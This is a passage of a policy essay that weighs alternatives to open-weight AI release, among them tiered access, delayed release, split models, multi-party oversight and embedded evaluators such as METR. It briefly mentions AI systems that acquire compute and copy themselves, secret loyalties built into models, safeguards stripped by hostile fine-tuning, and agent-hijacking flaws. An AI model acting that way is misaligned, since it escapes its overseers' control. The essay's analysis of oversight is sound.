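Letting only approved researchers download the weights is much safer than releasing them publicly, but the developer still can't reliably recall them. If 100 laboratories hold the weights and each has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking them (invented figures), the chance of at least one leak in a year is 63%. If researchers use the model in a sandbox instead, the developer keeps control of the weights and can close the sandbox.

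Toh and Jain divide AI systems into three tiers. Systems for learning would have limited abilities and open weights, and people could use them anonymously. Systems for research and development would be open or restricted depending on their abilities, and users of the more capable ones would be identified. The most capable systems would never be available for public download. Vetted organisations would use them through a service that logs activity and can revoke access.

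Each system gets four ratings from 1 to 3, for capability ($C$), autonomy ($A$), the consequences of its field of use ($D$), and its purpose and safety record ($S$). The highest rating decides the tier:

$$T = \max\{T_C,\,T_A,\,T_D,\,T_S\}$$

A tutoring program that can also acquire computing resources and start copies of itself would therefore belong in the top tier, even if its developer sells it only to schools. The safety rating depends partly on whether safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. If they don't, the system gets the narrowest access its tier permits or temporarily moves up a tier. Every model in the TamperBench tests gave harmful answers after the worst attack, so a strict regulator would probably restrict most of the capable open models.

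Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes to assign the tiers, under criteria from an international standards body. This would move the decision from developers to states. They admit that restricting the most capable systems concentrates capability, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish anyway. *Beyond the Binary* cites DeepSeek as an example of the last problem. In May 2025, the company published a version of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks than Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had flagged that month as a possible weapons risk.

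Tiers also do little to reduce the concentration of power. Outsiders get unrestricted copies only of models that regulators consider too weak to be dangerous, and those are usually too weak to match the models that governments and laboratories have. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that some future models may be unsafe to open at any tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

### Publishing last year's model

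Another compromise is to publish each model once a better one has replaced it. Elon Musk's company xAI did this in August 2025, when it released the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year.

Delaying the release of a model's weights lets the developer test the model with newer methods before publishing it. If Meta had waited until 2025 to publish Llama 3.1 405B, it could have tried reasoning training on the model first. The developer also learns from a year or more of real use, and defenders get time to prepare.

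The effect of a delayed release depends on what other developers publish. While the best open models trail the best closed ones by some months, releasing a two-year-old model adds almost nothing to anyone's power to help or harm. If every developer waited two years, the lag would grow to at least two years. A hospital that wants a private translator might not mind, but an opposition party facing a government with the newest models would be much worse off than it is now. Once a delayed model is out, people can alter it like any other open model.

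### Split models and hardware locks

Some schemes would give users part of a model while the developer keeps a veto. In a split model, the user's computer runs some layers of the network and the developer's server runs the others. The user can study and change the local part, but the model doesn't work without the server. Under hardware locking, a model runs only on secure machines the developer has approved.

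Casper and colleagues doubt that either is practical yet. An attacker can try to reconstruct a split model's hidden layers, or train replacements on their output. In research on small models, attackers reconstruct small hidden portions easily. Nobody knows how much harder this becomes as the model or the hidden portion grows. Splitting also slows the model down, because the two computers must communicate for every fragment of text. If each exchange takes a twentieth of a second, a 10,000-fragment answer takes more than eight minutes longer.

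Hardware locking needs specialised machines that many developers and users can't afford, and it would be hard to maintain across the many kinds of equipment in use. Casper and colleagues expect it to suit niche uses at best. They are similarly doubtful about publishing an encrypted model that can process only inputs encrypted by the developer. Current methods handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Kimi K3 is at least 28,000 times larger.

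Even if these schemes worked perfectly, they would give users more privacy or flexibility than an ordinary service does, but they wouldn't protect users from the developer, who could still switch the model off.

### Access for several institutions

Where an ability is too dangerous to publish, Davidson and colleagues propose sharing it among bodies such as outside auditors, state AI safety institutes and different branches of government, and having several parties monitor its use.

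Who gets access would depend on the ability. For example, if a model's skill at political strategy were too disruptive to release to the public, all political parties and some foreign governments should still have access to it. Employees and auditors should share access to AI research abilities, so that no insider can build a secret loyalty into a model that others lack the tools to find.

This comes closer than most alternatives to what defenders of open weights want. An opposition party could use the same model as the president, and neither could quietly retrain it. But if the company hosts the model, the government might order the company to cut off the opposition, as it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026. So the opposition needs a legal right to use the model and a court willing to enforce that right.

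Government institutes already have some access to models, but only by agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary arrangements with the American institute, CAISI, and its British counterpart, AISI. CAISI received an early version of ChatGPT Agent and later found two flaws that could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using. This was useful to OpenAI's customers but gave CAISI no say over what OpenAI builds.

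Davidson and colleagues also recommend dividing decision-making. Contracts could let a company and a government each veto especially dangerous projects. Allied countries could form a joint committee, as the United States, Britain and Canada did for nuclear weapons in the Quebec Agreement of 1943. If a government merged its country's AI laboratories into one project, several companies could receive licences to adapt the resulting model and sell access to it.

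They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to bar any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. With several suppliers, the army still has working equipment if one company fails or withdraws. Of the three routes to a coup, using several suppliers helps most with secret loyalties, because one company's systems can monitor another's. It helps less against a president who wants every system to obey him openly, because he can make suppliers compete and give the contract to whichever one resists least.

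### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In October 2026 Anthropic began letting six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, work inside the company. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted text.

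Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Some of its evaluators have less freedom than others. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

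OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and in November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, the four evaluators can see unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

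Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

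METR's earlier study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, separate from the new programme, suggests how much such access can achieve. In the heavily redacted *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR freely gave its main conclusions about risk but had to leave out most of the evidence it had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He said the details could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

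METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A company with full control over its evaluator would probably have kept that finding out of the review.

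SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisors, Anthropic can end METR's access, although it would have to explain why.

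Embedded evaluators, unlike people who download open weights, can examine models that a company hasn't released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But evaluators can only examine the models and report what they find, so the public learns more about the companies' private advantage without getting a share of it.

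### Public computing power

None of this gives people chips, but a government can buy them and lend them to universities, small companies and public bodies. America's 2025 AI Action Plan supports wider access to computing, as Commey notes. At the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 100 installations of Kimi K3, with the recommended 64 chips each, would cost about $224 million a year. Many national governments could afford that, though 6,400 chips would still be a small fraction of what the largest companies run.

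Public computers are most useful together with open weights, because researchers can then run and modify a strong model they couldn't otherwise afford to run. Without open weights, people can still use public computers to train their own models. Swiss universities trained Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights, on a public supercomputer and released it in 2025. It is far smaller than the leading models, so people who take this route gain independence but end up with a much less capable model.

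The operator also decides who may use the machines and can usually see what runs on them, so a researcher investigating the government might prefer a commercial host.

### Permission and independence

Defenders of open weights can object that almost all of these proposals leave users dependent on someone's permission, while anyone who has downloaded a model can run it without that permission. The developer, a regulator or a ministry can withdraw access, probably just when somebody uses it to challenge them. People who depend on permission may also be more cautious long before anyone threatens to withdraw it. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its report, and an opposition party may hesitate to plan a campaign on a service that its opponents can monitor.

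The counter-reply is that societies usually control dangerous powers by dividing them. Judges can restrain a government without an army, because officials generally obey court orders and removing a judge takes more than one person's decision. Similarly, a right to use a model that only a legislature and a court acting together can remove is much stronger than permission that a company can withdraw at any time. This arrangement also leaves someone able to shut down a dangerous model.

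Suppose three independent bodies control access to a model, and any two of them can cut off a user. Each has a 10% yearly chance of wanting to cut off a critic for bad reasons, and a 90% chance of acting when a user is truly dangerous. (These figures are invented.) If each body's chance is $p$, the chance that at least two agree is

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

The chance of wrongly cutting off the critic falls from 10% under a single body to 2.8%, and the chance of stopping the dangerous user rises from 90% to 97.2%. Dividing the decision therefore improves both results, which neither an ordinary closed service nor an open release can do.

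The improvement depends on the three bodies being independent of one another. Three agencies whose heads can be fired by the same president may behave like a single agency. The company that runs the servers must also obey the three bodies rather than its own chief executive. To ensure this, each body could hold its own copy of the weights, but if each copy had a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would rise to about 6%.

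No country has yet built such a system for AI. Evaluators get their access through contracts and promises, and the American government can apparently still order a model's withdrawal with a letter. Defenders of openness can fairly say that people can already download open weights, while the institutions proposed as an alternative don't exist yet.

Divided oversight also works only for people whose institutions are willing to defend them. A legislator in a functioning democracy might get a guaranteed account and a right of appeal to a judge. The Iranian dissident who runs a model on her laptop would get neither from her own country, because the bodies that controlled access there would answer to the government she is protesting against.
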